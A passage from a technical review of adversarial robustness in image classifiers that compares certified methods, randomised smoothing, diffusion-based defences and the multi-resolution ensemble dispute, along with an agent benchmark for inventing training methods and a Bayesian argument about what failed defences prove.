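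The exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is unknown, and the easy upper bound, the product of the most that each layer can stretch distances, is too loose to be useful. For 20 layers that can each double a distance, the bound is about a million. Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use layers that rotate the list of numbers at each position in the image, shift some of the numbers to a neighbouring position, and replace some with their absolute values. They prove that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. This is a severe restriction, because it excludes the edge detectors and blurring filters of ordinary networks.

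Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. The clouds of noisy copies around two similar images largely overlap, so a small change to the image cannot shift the vote much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the label is safe within an ℓ2 distance of

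(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this is 0.32. The program can only estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Prach and Lampert say that it usually takes several thousand predictions per image.

Neither method comes close to covering the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Covering that distance with σ = 0.25 would require the winning class to lose no more than about two votes in a trillion. With σ = 1 it would need only 96% of the votes, but the noise would be as large as the difference between black and white.

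The table shows the certified accuracy of the best networks that Hu and colleagues trained.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing can also certify robustness in other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a version fast enough for small devices. It certified about 76% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 length of 3, but an 8/255 attack can reach an ℓ1 length of 96.

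For ℓ∞ budgets, many researchers use interval bound propagation. This method replaces each colour value with the range the attacker can reach and calculates the resulting range at every layer. These ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats related quantities as if they could vary separately. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2. Training can keep a network's ranges narrow, but it greatly reduces accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared the leading methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and required only 25% certified accuracy and 40% clean accuracy for inclusion.

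These low figures are weak evidence that robust classifiers are hard to learn. A network can be robust even if nobody can prove it, and certified training rejects such networks along with the fragile ones.

A different result looks more like a computational barrier, which would make unrelated methods stall at about the same level. Prach and Lampert cite a large study in which certified networks with very different designs and training costs reached similar accuracy, and they suggest that something more fundamental limits them. Hu and colleagues' comparison shows the same pattern, with seven earlier designs all scoring between 76.4% and 78.3% at a perturbation size of 36/255 when synthetic images were added to the training data.

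But these seven methods are closely related, since they all limit the Lipschitz constant. They also used networks with no more than 83 million weights, and Hu and colleagues outperformed them with 512 million. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels in four steps raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the last step helped about as much as the first. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a larger network had lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than a smaller one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and adding synthetic images fixed it. Network size and data therefore seem to explain much of the shared plateau.

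### Defences that use generative models

In a defence called purification, a diffusion model cleans an image before it reaches a classifier. The defence adds random noise to the image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's change without erasing the object.

A generative model can also act as the classifier itself. For each class y, it estimates how probable the image x would be if it showed that class, then picks the class with the largest value of

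p(x | y) · p(y).

A diffusion model can make this comparison by adding noise to the image, trying to remove the noise once for each class, and checking which class gives the smallest error. Such a classifier might be robust because it has to account for the whole image, rather than just the features that separate the classes most easily.

The tagged generator task shows that a generative classifier need not be robust, because a faint pattern can dominate it just as it dominates an ordinary classifier. No fast program can tell the two classes apart by the bits after the tag, so a generative model that is feasible to learn and run treats those bits as random in both classes. Every string of class 1 has the tag 1, so if an attacker sets the tag to 0, the model gives class 1 a probability of zero and assigns every string to class 0.

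The robustness of these defences is also easy to overestimate. Purification is random and takes many steps, which makes useful gradients difficult to calculate, so a standard attack can fail even if the defence is weak. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop because they often only hinder gradient-based attacks. According to Brau and colleagues, stronger or better-tuned attacks have also weakened denoising front ends. Early robustness figures for a purifier are therefore weak evidence until someone has attacked the complete system, including its noise.

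Smoothing can avoid this problem. It works with any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary network. The certificate holds against any future attack, but only for the small perturbations that smoothing can cover.

### Ensembles modelled on the eye

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from human vision. The eye makes constant tiny movements, and its resolution drops away from the centre of the visual field, so people never see a single frozen image. Their classifier receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with its own random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.

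They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network call a dog a car, the network's earlier layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. They therefore combine many layers' predictions by a vote. Their voting rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so an attacker gains little by fooling only one or two layers.

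Under AutoAttack, this method seemed to match or beat the results of years of work on adversarial training, without using adversarial training. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported that a stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to nearly zero.

Fort replied in January 2025 with *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes could grow to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr had acknowledged the mistake in December. Fort tested a larger ensemble that used all 54 layers against a correctly limited attack and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

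Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then corrected their own earlier work in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the ensemble with the public code and attacked it on 100 test images per dataset, keeping within the budget. They found that the random changes to the image and the CrossMax rule made the ensemble's gradients misleading. To deal with the random changes, they averaged over many random runs. To get around CrossMax, they computed the attack on a version that averages the layers' scores, then tested the result on the real ensemble.

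| Measurement at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| The same with adversarial training added | 78% | 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, strongest attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, larger ensemble, limited attack | not reported | over 20% |
| Best adversarially trained network on RobustBench | 73.71% | 42.66% |

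Little disagreement remains, as both sides now find some robustness, but far less than adversarial training achieves. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger ensembles or the adversarially trained ones, because neither the models nor their training code was public. The 78% and 51% figures therefore rely on AutoAttack, which overstated the robust accuracy of the public CIFAR-10 version by about 51 points.

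A standard check would have given earlier warning that the original attack was unreliable. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack to see whether it finds them. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a classifier will be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people. An unlimited attack on the ensemble towards "cat" does produce cat-like shapes, but the ensemble is still not very robust, so meaningful-looking attacks are not enough. Fort also reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a few given classes, agreed with the ensemble that a successfully attacked image of a house showed a road and one of the sea showed a mountain. Some of the ensemble's errors may therefore be on images that no longer show their original class, but two pictures are too few to estimate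 how many.

### Spending more computation on each image

Smoothing and purification use far more computation per image than an ordinary network does. If robust accuracy kept rising with added computation, that would favour the view that robust classifiers exist but need far more computation to run. Smoothing provides little support for this view. It makes most of its thousands of predictions to measure the vote precisely enough for a certificate, and networks with a limited Lipschitz constant provide certificates after one run.

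Reasoning models use computation more flexibly. These are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many accept images. Such a model could examine the parts of a picture in turn and notice, for example, that the fur and ears don't match its first guess at the label.

However, systems that need a lot of computation are hard to attack properly, so their apparent robustness can be misleading. Against the multi-resolution ensemble, Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 random runs at each step, or up to 40,000 gradient calculations for one image. The same attack on a system that needs 1,000 network runs per answer would take up to 40 million. A tester without enough computing power for this has to use images computed to fool some other network. If longer reasoning reduced errors on those images, the model might have become more robust,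 or the borrowed attack might suit it less well. Experiments on people have the same weakness, since they also rely on images computed to fool networks.

If longer reasoning does improve robustness, that would suggest that today's compact networks are unlikely to include a robust classifier. It would not show that robust classifiers are infeasible to run, since a model that takes a minute to classify a photograph is slow but usable.

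### Letting AI agents search for a training method

Researchers can also have AI agents search for ways to make classifiers robust. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 140 tasks that require inventing a better machine-learning method, and one of the tasks is adversarial training. The agent can change the training loss and the attack used during training, but not the data, the network design, the optimiser or the final evaluation. Its method has to work in one setting on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. The agent sees the code of the existing methods it has to beat, including plain adversarial training and TRADES, and gets at most 20 actions, of which three can be test runs.

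For each measurement, the worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The table shows the average scores for the benchmark's eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which include adversarial training, privacy and the removal of poisoned data.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best existing human methods | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.6 |
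| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.2 |

Experts who examined some of the agents' adversarial-training methods in detail called GPT-5.4's the most distinctive of the five. It made the training attack also shrink the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and gave more weight to images where that gap was already small. Qwen 3.6 Plus combined a TRADES-style attack with extra weight on images the network misclassified under attack. Its method did best of the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worst on MNIST. Across the whole benchmark, the experts found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown.

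These results are very weak evidence about whether robust learning is hard. Three test runs are a tiny search, and much stronger models have come out since. The rules also prohibited more images, larger networks and longer training, which have helped most on CIFAR-10. Early stopping had already matched nearly all the gains from earlier training algorithms, so adjusting the loss may not help much more.

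### How much failed searches prove

Suppose someone gives each of the five answers a probability of 20%. Researchers then try ten new methods, and all ten fail. If a good algorithm were within reach and each method had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of ten failures would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Under the other four answers, failure was certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an algorithm is within reach drops from 20% to 8%, but the probability of the hardness account rises only from 20% to 23%. The probabilities of the other three answers (too little data, classifiers that are infeasible to run, and no robust classifier at all) rise by the same amount.

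If the ten methods were variations on one idea and would all have succeeded or failed together, the chance of failure would be 90%. The probability of the hardness account would then rise only from 20% to 20.4%. These invented numbers illustrate how much the change in probability depends on how different the methods are from one another.

The many published defences are less varied than their number suggests. Zhang and colleagues recognise only three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, certified training and randomised smoothing. They had hoped that the multi-resolution ensemble would be a fourth. In practice, the three established approaches all train networks by gradient descent, mostly on the same few collections of labelled still images. Many of the defences that failed added noise or an awkward operation to a network trained in the usual way, rather than changing how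 it learned. Children also learn from moving scenes, touch and action, which hardly any of this work tests.

An idea can also be good even if an attempt to use it fails. Zhang and colleagues point out that both standard adversarial training and its later fast version revived ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.
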